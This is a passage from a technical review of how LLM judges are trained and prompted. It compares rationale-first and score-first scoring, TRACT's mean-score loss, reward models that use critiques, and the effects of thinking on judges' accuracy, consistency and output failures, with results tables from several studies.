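(ŷ − y\*)², where ŷ = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here y\* is the correct score. To see what this changes, suppose that the correct score for Sam's email was 2, while the judge still has the probabilities given above. A language model computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, before turning these numbers into probabilities, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each logit up or down in training (the derivative of the loss with its sign reversed):

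| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push from cross-entropy | −0.05 | +0.90 | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Push from squared error | +0.38 | +0.45 | +0.53 | −0.45 | −0.90 |

If the correct score is 2, cross-entropy raises the logit for 2 and lowers the logit for every other score in proportion to that score's current probability. When the model gives 3 more probability than 5, cross-entropy lowers the logit for 3 more than the logit for 5, although 3 is much closer to the correct score. Squared error on the mean score can lower the logit for 5 the most and even raise the one for 3, because moving probability from 5 to 3 brings the mean closer to 2.

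Squared error has a weakness of its own. If the right score is 3, a judge that gives probabilities of 0.5 to both 1 and 5 has a mean of 3 and therefore no loss at all. It also can't teach a model to write, since it applies only to the score. TRACT therefore adds the two losses together:

L = λ × (ŷ − y\*)² − log p(rationale, y\* | input)

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the rationale and the score. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments, and Chiang and colleagues found that most values between 0.2 and 10 also beat cross-entropy alone. The judge has to train on both terms at the same time, because when they trained it with cross-entropy first and squared error afterwards, it often could not finish its rationales properly.

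Training has two stages, with a step between them that produces new data:

1. A base model trains with the combined loss on GPT-4's rationales and the original scores.
2. The resulting judge writes its own rationale and score for every training example. The researchers throw away this score and attach the original one to the new rationale.
3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on these new examples, again with the combined loss. This copy is the finished judge.

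When used, the judge writes a rationale that ends with "So the overall score is". A program then computes the mean score from the probabilities of the digits at the next position. The second stage doubles training time, from about 50 to 100 hours on a single graphics processor.

### The loss mattered more than the rationale

The results let one compare the effect of the rationales with the effect of the new loss. These are the average correlations on the four test sets:

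| Base model and scoring method | No rationale | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, cross-entropy, sampled score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Mistral-7B, squared error, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy, sampled score | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, squared error, mean score | 0.642 | 0.675 |

For Mistral, changing the loss and scoring method improved the score-only judge by 0.135. Adding rationales improved the cross-entropy judge by only 0.069 and the squared-error judge by 0.027. The score-only judge with squared error also did better than Prometheus 2 of the same size, which reached 0.591 after training on rationales and an additional dataset of comparisons.

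The remaining advantage of rationales varies by benchmark. On Feedback Bench, TRACT and the score-only version are equal for both base models, and on FLASK the difference is 0.009 for Mistral and zero for Llama. Almost all of the gain comes from Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, which have 320 responses each. The largest improvement is on Vicuna Bench, from 0.541 to 0.650 for Llama. TRACT also requires more computation, because it generates a whole rationale before the score, while a score-only judge computes the probabilities of just one token.

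A judge that takes the mean does at least reduce the need for repeated runs. Developers often have a judge grade the same response several times and average the scores. This helped the judge trained with cross-entropy, but even with several rationales it was still less accurate than TRACT with one. TRACT hardly improved with more rationales, probably because the mean already removes the randomness of sampling a score.

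### Why rationales from GPT-4 were not enough

Chiang and colleagues also trained versions of the Mistral judge with one part of TRACT changed:

| Version | Rationales in the training data | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACT | the judge's own | 0.650 |
| First stage only | GPT-4's | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy loss, mean score | the judge's own | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy loss, sampled score | the judge's own | 0.521 |
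| Second stage continues from the first-stage judge | the judge's own | 0.515 |

The squared-error loss and the mean did not help when the judge was trained on GPT-4's rationales. This first-stage judge scored 0.556, about the same as the ordinary cross-entropy judge (0.557) and well below the squared-error judge without rationales (0.623), so adding GPT-4's rationales made the squared-error judge worse. The judge's own rationales did not help by themselves, since with cross-entropy and sampled scores they gave 0.521, less than GPT-4's rationales gave under the same conditions. The improvement came from combining the judge's own rationales with the squared-error loss and the mean. Taking the mean accounted for most of it, raising the score from 0.521 to 0.617 without any change in training.

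To find out what was wrong with GPT-4's rationales, the researchers tested the first-stage judge on its own training examples. They gave it GPT-4's rationale for each response and measured the typical error of its score (the root mean square error, in points on the 1 to 5 scale). Then they had the same judge write its own rationales and score the same responses:

| Judge | Error with the rationales it trained on | Error with rationales it wrote itself |
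|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| After the second stage | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first-stage judge had an error of 0.12 when it read GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 when it read its own. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two kinds of text, and add that the judge may have memorised the training rationales. After the second stage the difference disappeared, and the judge's error on its own rationales fell to 0.45. This is still much higher than 0.12, but 0.63 is the relevant comparison because a judge in use always has to read its own rationales.

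Another explanation is that these rationales reveal the score, because GPT-4 was given the target score when it wrote them. A rationale saying that an email is polite but contains some casual wording is nearly a copy of the rubric's description of a 3. A judge trained on such examples can learn to infer the score from the rationale without learning much about how to assess the email. Any mistake in its own rationale then carries over into its score.

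In the second stage, the rationale comes from a judge that did not receive the target score. Some of these rationales support a 4 when the correct score is 3. The finished judge therefore has to learn how far to rely on its own rationale, and to spread its probabilities over several scores when the rationale is unreliable. This would explain why taking the mean helped so much after training on self-written rationales and so little for Prometheus 2, which was trained on rationales from GPT-4. Nobody has tested this directly.

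Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 200 of its own rationales and 200 of the first-stage judge's on a scale from 1 to 5, according to whether they followed the rubric and described the response correctly. GPT-4's rationales averaged 4.78 and the first-stage judge's averaged 4.50. Training on the first-stage judge's rationales still produced the better judge, so a rationale's rated quality is a poor guide to its value as training data.

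### Do these results hold for newer models?

Zhang and colleagues retrained TRACT for the *REAL* experiments. Their Mistral judge averaged 0.632, slightly below the original 0.650. The second stage was again important, since the same model averaged only 0.556 after squared-error training on GPT-4's rationales.

With Qwen3-8B, a newer base model, the second stage contributed much less:

| Test set | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4's rationales | Qwen3-8B, its own rationales (TRACT) |
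|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 0.843 | 0.949 |
| FLASK | 0.492 | 0.514 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.599 | 0.505 |
| MT Bench | 0.541 | 0.558 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.631 |

Most of the improvement is on the benchmark that resembles the training data, and the result on Vicuna Bench got clearly worse. The mismatch between GPT-4's rationales and the judge's own may matter less for a stronger model, or the second stage may overfit the judge to the Feedback Collection.

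Large models may have less to learn from this data in general. Without any training as a judge, Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.543 on FLASK and 0.508 on Vicuna Bench. After squared-error training on GPT-4's rationales, the correlations were 0.521 and 0.519. On MT Bench, however, the same training raised the correlation from 0.425 to 0.611. Reinforcement learning, which lets the judge try out different rationales, improved on all of these figures. The experiments didn't include a judge trained without rationales, so they don't show whether a Qwen3 judge needs rationales.

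### Training a judge to write the score first

A judge can also learn from explanations without depending on them when it scores. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained judges that compare two answers by writing a score for each and then an explanation. GPT-4 supplied the scores and explanations for 100,000 pairs of answers from 11 open models. The results are history by now, because the judges build on Vicuna, a chat model of the same period, but the study includes a direct comparison of the two orders. The 7-billion-parameter judges in this comparison trained on 3,500 examples:

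| Measure | Score first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 75.54% |
| Same result after swapping the two answers | 73.45% | 74.39% |
| Result favours whichever answer comes first | 19.83% | 15.05% |
| Result favours whichever answer comes second | 6.72% | 10.56% |

Explaining first did not make the verdicts more accurate. It reduced the judge's bias towards the first answer, but the verdict still changed with the order of the answers for about a quarter of the pairs, almost as often as before.

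Zhu and colleagues put the score first so that the user can stop the judge before it writes the explanation. On eight graphics processors, the small judge took 50 minutes to grade 5,000 pairs with explanations and 3 minutes without them. Adding copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped took less computation and reduced position bias more than explaining first did. It raised the share of consistent results from 73.45% to 78.89%, and agreement with GPT-4 rose slightly too. Training on 100,000 examples instead of 3,500 also helped more than changing the order did, raising agreement to 83.71%.

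Score-first judges could be accurate by the standards of 2023. On a test set labeled by people, the largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with the labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The essay grader in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* also did better with the score first. Explanations may still be useful as training data in both cases, because a score-first judge also trains on the text after the score, which changes the same parameters that produce the score. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a judge trained on the scores alone, which the JudgeLM comparison doesn't include.

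### Passing a written rationale to a reward model

Another way to combine the two is to have a language model write the rationale, then give it to a reward model along with the instruction and the response. The reward model's value head outputs the reward. Like the mean in TRACT, this reward can take any value, so two responses rarely tie, but it doesn't correspond to a level on a rubric.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used separate models for the two jobs. They collected 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one, and had one of six language models write a critique of each answer. They then trained reward models with and without the critiques. In the same year, Ankner and colleagues proposed Critique-out-Loud, in which the reward model writes the critique itself. The table shows the average accuracy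 of Ye and colleagues' reward models over the four parts of RewardBench:

| Starting point of the reward model | No critiques | Critiques from Llama-2-7B-Chat | Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base version | 49.7% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, base version | 56.5% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already fine-tuned | 69.5% | 61.2% | 70.4% |

Good critiques helped a lot when the reward model started from a base model without fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues estimated that one high-quality critique was worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But for Command R, which had already been fine-tuned and trained on preferences, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by less than one percentage point, and critiques from the other five models lowered it. On PandaLM, a second test with human labels, Command R's accuracy fell from 63.4% without critiques to 51.3%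 with GPT-4 Turbo's.

These models are old, but the pattern is still relevant because most of the judges described above also start from fine-tuned models. A reward model that can already assess a response may gain little from another model's assessment, and it can lose accuracy if it learns to rely on weak assessments.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, had a single 7-billion-parameter model do both jobs for answers about images and videos. The model has one output layer that writes a rationale and another that computes the reward. More than 50 annotators ranked the answers in the training data and gave short reasons, and GPT-4o expanded these reasons into fuller rationales. The total loss is the sum of the cross-entropy loss on the rationale and the Bradley-Terry loss on the rewards. The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs of answers:

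| Version | Pairs in the right order | Questions with every pair in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| No training on rationales | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on the expanded rationales | 85% | 67% |
| Reads the annotators' reasons during the test | 93% | 87% |

The first and third versions learned from the same preferences, so the ten-point difference between them is good evidence that the rationales helped, although it amounts to only about 17 pairs. The effect depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on questions with long answers and from 70% to 92% on videos, but fell from 79% to 71% on questions with short answers and from 69% to 66% on safety. Rationales may help most when the judge has a lot to check.

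The 93% in the last row has the same problem as the first-stage judge's low error with GPT-4's rationales. The people who wrote the reasons also decided which answer was better, so their reasons reveal the ranking that the model is supposed to predict. Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that accurate rationales are essential, but part of the jump from 85% to 93% may come from this leak. The same leak exists in training, where the reward layer reads rationales based on the annotators' reasons, but in use it has to rely on the model's own rationales. A second training stage on the model's own rationales, like TRACT's, might reduce this mismatch, but the researchers did not try one.

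## Does explaining first help general-purpose models used as judges?

Researchers can compare explaining first with answering at once in a general-purpose model by changing the prompt. But "explaining first" can mean writing a short explanation when the prompt asks for one, which most models can do, or using a thinking mode, in which many newer models write out long working before they answer. Developers usually train the thinking mode on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, rather than on judging.

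Explaining first could make a judge more accurate, so that its choices match the correct labels more often. It could also make the judge more consistent, so that it makes the same choice when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the two answers. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example if it always prefers the longer answer.

### Thinking makes small judges better at comparing answers

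*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen 3 models with thinking switched on and off. The judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, and the researchers showed them every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the benchmark's four parts. Chat Hard contains pairs with subtle differences, and Reasoning consists of maths and programming:

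| Part of RewardBench | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the average by about ten points for each model. The gain was large on Reasoning and small on Safety. Even with thinking, the smallest model did worse than chance on Chat Hard and Safety. Thinking also helped in other languages, raising the score on a multilingual version of the benchmark from 75.57 to 84.45.

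For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as answering at once. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and raised the average by only 4.5 points. On Safety, however, a detailed rubric was more accurate than thinking (95.3% against 87.7%). The researchers' explanation is that safety judgments depend on a policy, such as what counts as a proper refusal, and a judge that lacks the policy can't work it out by thinking longer.

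Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Thinking again helped most with maths and programming. On questions of safety and knowledge it helped little, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers then read individual cases and found three patterns:

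- Thinking helps when the judge has to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation.
- It is redundant when the better answer is obvious, as with many short factual questions. The judge reaches the same verdict either way.
- It can mislead when the judge widens the question and brings in considerations that have nothing to do with it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, which decides for each pair whether the judge should think. The aim is to get as many correct verdicts as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget. In its simplest form, the rule is to switch thinking on when

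p₁ − p₀ > λ × (c₁ − c₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a correct verdict with and without thinking, c₁ and c₀ are the numbers of tokens used, and λ is a penalty per token that training adjusts until token use stays within the budget. If λ is 0.0001 and thinking takes 1,000 extra tokens, the router switches thinking on only when it would raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.1. It would do so for a maths problem where the chance would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, but not for a factual question where it would rise from 0.90 to 0.92.

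The prices and chances may be wrong for questions unlike the training data, so the full method gives extra weight in training to pairs that the chosen mode judged wrongly, and to expensive pairs when it checks the budget. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than other routers when the questions changed.

### Scores are often more accurate without an explanation

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) suggests the opposite. It tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, the only one of the four trained as a judge. Each model scored answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a brief explanation. The answer with the higher score counted as the judge's choice, and a tie earned half a point.

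The researchers used either the most likely score or, as in TRACT, the mean. With the mean, scoring without explaining first was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. The cases combine the four judges, two formats (scoring the answers in separate prompts or in the same one) and five test sets. Four of the test sets are the parts of RewardBench, and the fifth is a set of MT Bench pairs on which all the human voters agreed. Without Prometheus 2, the count is 21 of 30.

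These are the overall accuracies on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer in a separate prompt:

| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, at once | Mean score, explanation first | Mean score, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

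Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when using the mean score and 1.4 points when using the most likely score. Prometheus 2 gained the most, even though its developers had trained it to write a rationale first. They had also trained it on a scale from 1 to 5, so this was not its usual task.

The mean score does better than the most likely score partly because it breaks ties. When the judges scored without explaining first, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the mean scores had an accuracy of 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

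The result was different when the judges named the better answer instead of scoring both. Without an explanation, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama, from 63.9% to 59.1% for Mistral, and from 69.7% to 48.8% for Prometheus 2, which is no better than guessing. Only GPT-4o improved, from 88.6% to 90.5%, but it got slightly worse on MT Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suspect that comparing two answers in one step is too hard for the smaller models. If the judge scores both answers in the same prompt, the first score already serves as an intermediate step, so there is much less need for an explanation.

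GPT-4o also did better without intermediate steps when ranking a whole list of answers. On MT Bench, its accuracy was 85.9% when it wrote the ranking directly and 83.5% when it first compared every pair. The researchers tried only one explanation prompt for each format and one explanation per judgment, so a better prompt or an average over several explanations might have narrowed the gap.

### How a rationale narrows the spread of scores

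The reason for the scoring result may be that a written rationale commits the judge to one view of the response. In the example of Sam's email, 60% of the judge's rationales were about the casual phrases and 40% about the polite request. Suppose that the scores have these probabilities:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the rationale about casual phrases | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.90 |
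| After the rationale about the polite request | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.80 |
| Both, weighted 60 to 40 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 3.26 |

The last row combines both rationales, but a judge that has written one no longer takes the other into account, so its mean score is either 2.90 or 3.80. Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judges pick the most likely token at every step of the explanation, which produces the same rationale each time. If that rationale is the one about casual phrases, the email always gets 2.90, and the 40% chance of a more favourable rationale has no effect on the score. This can change a ranking. Another draft with a mean of 3.10 after either rationale should rank just below Sam's, which has a mean of 3.26 across both, but it would rank above Sam's at 2.90.

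The law of total variance shows how much of the spread disappears:

Var(score) = average of Var(score | rationale) + Var(mean score | rationale)

In the example, the total variance is 0.51. The first term, the uncertainty about the score that remains after the judge writes a rationale, is 0.32. The second term, which comes from the difference between the two rationales, is 0.19. A single run can't measure this second term because it produces only one rationale.

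Measurements on RewardBench fit this account. When the models explained first, the standard deviation of their score probabilities on the scale from 1 to 9 fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. After an explanation, the mean is therefore close to the most likely score, so using the mean instead helps less.

But a narrower spread is sometimes justified. Once the verifier in the Netflix example had found the faulty step, it had no good reason to leave any probability on "correct". The narrowing is harmful when several views of a response are reasonable and the rationale covers only one. We also don't know how close a direct answer comes to the weighted average in the last row. A model that answers at once does not work through both rationales, and its probabilities may be less accurate.

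### Does an explanation make judgments steadier?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test of judges' consistency that needs no correct labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and the main measure is the share of pairs whose two verdicts contradict each other. A second measure is the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking of the six answers. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are similar in quality.

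The judges normally explained their verdict first. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that asked for the verdict alone. On the easy version, this made 10 of the 13 judges less steady. On the hard version, it made 7 less steady and 6 steadier. These are the shares of contradictory pairs for eight of the judges on the hard version:

| Judge | Explanation first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
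| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation most, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The largest losses did occur in small or cheap models, but Qwen3-4B hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini became steadier without the explanation. The researchers also class DeepSeek-V3 as a strong judge and Qwen3-30B as a weak one, although Qwen3-30B was steadier when both explained their verdicts. The small change for Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to interpret because that model reasons before it answers, and it probably still did so when the shorter prompt removed the explanation.

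Prompting the judge to first write a rubric for each question and use it for all fifteen pairs helped more reliably, reducing contradictions by 16.1%. A judge that writes a new explanation for every pair can use different criteria each time, which a fixed rubric prevents. Some inconsistency may be unavoidable when the answers are so similar. When two people judged the same pair with the answers in opposite orders, their verdicts contradicted each other on 33.2% of a sample of the hard pairs.

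In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the small Qwen 3 judge, with 4 billion parameters, kept its verdict more often with thinking than without. After a swap of the two answers, it did so 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. When the researchers added misleading information to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the rates were 91.8% and 86.6%. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, they were 83.5% and 73.9%. Wang, Zhang and Choi, however, found that short explanations made severe bias towards one position more common.

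### Repeated judgments

Swapping the answers tests whether a judge is steady when the prompt changes. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, also tested what happens when nothing changes. Their judges read a response and a list of requirements, such as "two sentences" or "no letter e", and labelled each requirement as met, partly met or not met. There were 653 requirements in total. The researchers ran each judge five times at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and counted the requirements for which the label changed at least once:

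| Judge | Macro-F1, reasoning off | Macro-F1, reasoning on | Labels that changed, off | Labels that changed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.4% | 14.8% |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges but made three of them less consistent across runs. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge recognises each of the three labels, giving them equal weight. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 85% of the requirements were met. A judge that always answered "met" would have an accuracy of 0.85, higher than most of the real judges, but a macro-F1 of about 0.31.

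This is compatible with the finding that explanations narrow the spread of scores, because Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread left after a single rationale. A judge that writes a different rationale in each run can have a narrow spread every time and still reach different scores. In the email example, it would fairly strongly favour a 3 in one run and lean towards a 4 in the next. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning changes how a judge settles borderline cases and adds variation between runs.

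Reasoning also had mixed effects when the researchers reworded the prompt or the response without changing the correct labels. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 changed their labels slightly less often, but the two smaller models changed theirs more often. For example, rewording the response changed 4.5% of Haiku 4.5's labels without reasoning and 7.2% with it.

### Do a judge's scores agree with its own comparisons?

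A judge can also contradict itself by giving answer A the higher score but choosing answer B in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that explained their scores first. It found such conflicts, including cases where only one of the two methods gave a tie, in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the conflicts to 14.9% and 22.6%. So even after a written explanation, the probabilities contain information that a single score leaves out.

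The same study compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had retrained to reason at length. Scores and comparisons conflicted on 29.7% of pairs for the ordinary model and 58.8% for the reasoning model. The reasoning model also gave more comparisons that don't fit any ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics caused the model to lose judging ability. Because the two models differ in their training, the result doesn't show the effect of switching reasoning on or off in the same model.

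SAGE compares judges with and without explanations, and the result depends on the difficulty. Without explanations, scores and comparisons agreed less often for 9 of the 13 judges on the easy version, but more often for 9 of the 13 on the hard version.

### Training a judge to rate in a single pass

If judges do nearly as well without reasoning first, developers can train them on human scores alone. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with this approach. The judge rates critiques of arguments in subjects that have no answer key, such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Experts had rated the critiques but seldom explained their ratings, so there were few rationales to train on.

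The researchers first checked how much the models lost by answering at once. The prompt asked for one digit from 0 to 9, and a program computed the mean from the ten probabilities. This takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the model's computation to produce one token. The table shows the ranking error, which is lower when the judge orders the critiques more as the experts did:

| Model | Single pass | Reasoning first, three runs |
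|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning reduced the error by about 8% for Qwen and 23% for Opus. The comparison for Opus is less exact because Anthropic doesn't provide its token probabilities. With thinking switched off, its score was instead the average of eight ratings from 0 to 99.

They then trained the Qwen judge to rate in a single pass. Its target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating m:

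q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − m)² / 2σ²)

If m is 6 and σ is 1, for example, the target probability is about 0.40 for a score of 6, 0.24 each for 5 and 7, and 0.05 each for 4 and 8. Like the squared error in TRACT, this penalises distant scores more than close ones. It also penalises a judge that gets the right mean by splitting its probability between two extreme scores, which squared error does not.

Training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus with reasoning. On one of the five splits of the data, longer training on only 262 critiques reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053. Most of the improvement was in scoring weak critiques written by language models. On one test set, the untrained judge scored 29% of these at least 0.9 out of 1, and the trained judge scored none that high. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the judge had not just learned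 to recognise particular phrases. The experiment did not include a judge trained to reason first, so it shows that training without rationales can work, but not that it works better than training with them.

### Task, strength of model or way of reading the score?

These results would fit together if explanations helped with hard tasks and weak models, and hurt when one uses the mean score. Each part of this account has some support, but none of them is enough. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, because the effect varies even on the same maths and programming questions, those in the Reasoning part of RewardBench:

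| Judge and method | At once | Reasoning or explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, long thinking, names the better answer | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short explanation, names the better answer | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short explanation, scores each answer separately | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, short explanation, names the better answer | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o, short explanation, scores each answer separately | 88.0% | 87.0% |

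Every row except the first comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi and uses the probabilities instead of the most likely output. In their scoring tests, all four judges did better on these questions when they answered at once, in both formats. Reasoning therefore seems to help with maths and code when a model can think at length, or when a small model has to name a winner, but it doesn't help when a judge writes a short explanation before a score. A short explanation may commit the judge to a view without being long enough to find an error in a proof or a program.

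A model's strength is also a poor predictor of how much explaining first helps. Small models needed an explanation more than GPT-4o did when naming the better answer. But the three Qwen 3 models gained about the same from thinking despite their different sizes, the SAGE results don't follow the judges' ability, and Opus 4.8 gained more from reasoning than the weaker Qwen 3.6-27B.

How the score is read affects the size of the difference more than its direction. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the most likely score instead of the mean, scoring without a rationale still did better in 26 of their 40 cases and tied in two. The mean doesn't always favour direct scoring, since TRACT also uses it and its judges did slightly better with rationales.

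Whether the judge gives a score or a verdict, and whether it writes a few sentences or thinks at length, seem to matter at least as much. These two differences are hard to separate because the studies of thinking mostly used verdicts, while the study that favoured direct answers used short explanations. A fairer test would try all the combinations on one model. For now, the evidence supports thinking for comparisons that require checking. For scores from a model that doesn't think at length, it supports answering directly and taking the mean. The balance between explaining first and answering directly may be different for the successors to Opus 4.8, the strongest judge in these tests.

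## What makes a judge produce unusable output, and what prevents it?

A judge is only useful if a program can read its score. Five things can go wrong, shown here with Sam's email:

| Failure | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "Thanks a bunch" is too casual. "Thanks a bunch" is … |
| Text that never ends | One new remark after another, until the software stops the judge |
| Empty feedback | The email is fine in some ways. [RESULT] 3 |
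| Missing score | "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch" are too casual for a message to a manager. |
| Unexpected format | The email is polite but has some casual wording, so I would give it three out of five. |

Repetition and endless text usually lead to a missing score too, because the software stops the judge at a fixed number of tokens. Empty feedback is harder to notice, because a program that checks only for a number will still find one.

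A rationale-first judge is especially exposed to these failures because its score comes at the end of a long free text:

p(readable score) = p(rationale ends in time) × p(delimiter follows) × p(valid score follows)

If these probabilities are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, about 6% of outputs have no readable score. A score-first judge only has to begin with a valid score, which stays readable even if the explanation after it goes wrong.

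### What the [RESULT] delimiter can and can't do

Kim and colleagues gave no measurement to support their claim that the [RESULT] delimiter prevents degeneration, and they didn't say which failures they had seen without it.

A delimiter shows a program where the score is, and it may also help the judge produce the score. Without one, the judge has to switch from prose to a bare number at a point where another sentence is a likely continuation. In the training data, a score always comes right after [RESULT], so a judge that has written [RESULT] should give nearly all of the probability to the digits 1 to 5. But a judge that gets stuck repeating itself in the rationale never reaches the delimiter, so this explanation fits missing and badly formatted scores better than repetition.

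Different settings might have prevented some of Prometheus's failures. Kim and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1.0, with a repetition penalty of 1.03 and a limit of 256 output tokens. The software divides the logits by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty of 1.03 turns a logit of 10 into about 9.7, which cuts the token's odds by a quarter. The token limit ends loops early, but it also cuts off long rationales that are sound. Chiang and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for judges trained on the same data.

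At a temperature of 0, according to Kim and colleagues, judges could not write meaningful feedback. They gave no figures for this either.

Before training, many of Llama-2-Chat's outputs had no score that a program could easily read, even when variants such as "Score: 4 out of 5" were accepted. Solved examples in the prompt might have helped, but the inputs were too long to leave room for them. Prometheus didn't need this leniency after training, and neither did GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 when the prompt described the format well. Fine-tuning clearly taught the format, but the rationales may not have been necessary for this, because a judge trained on scores alone would also learn to write a single digit.

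### Why models repeat themselves

Loops are a particular problem for models that reason at length. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

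Many judges are also small models trained on a larger model's reasoning. But these percentages probably overstate the risk for a judge that writes a short rationale, because several ordinary chat models in the same study did not loop much.

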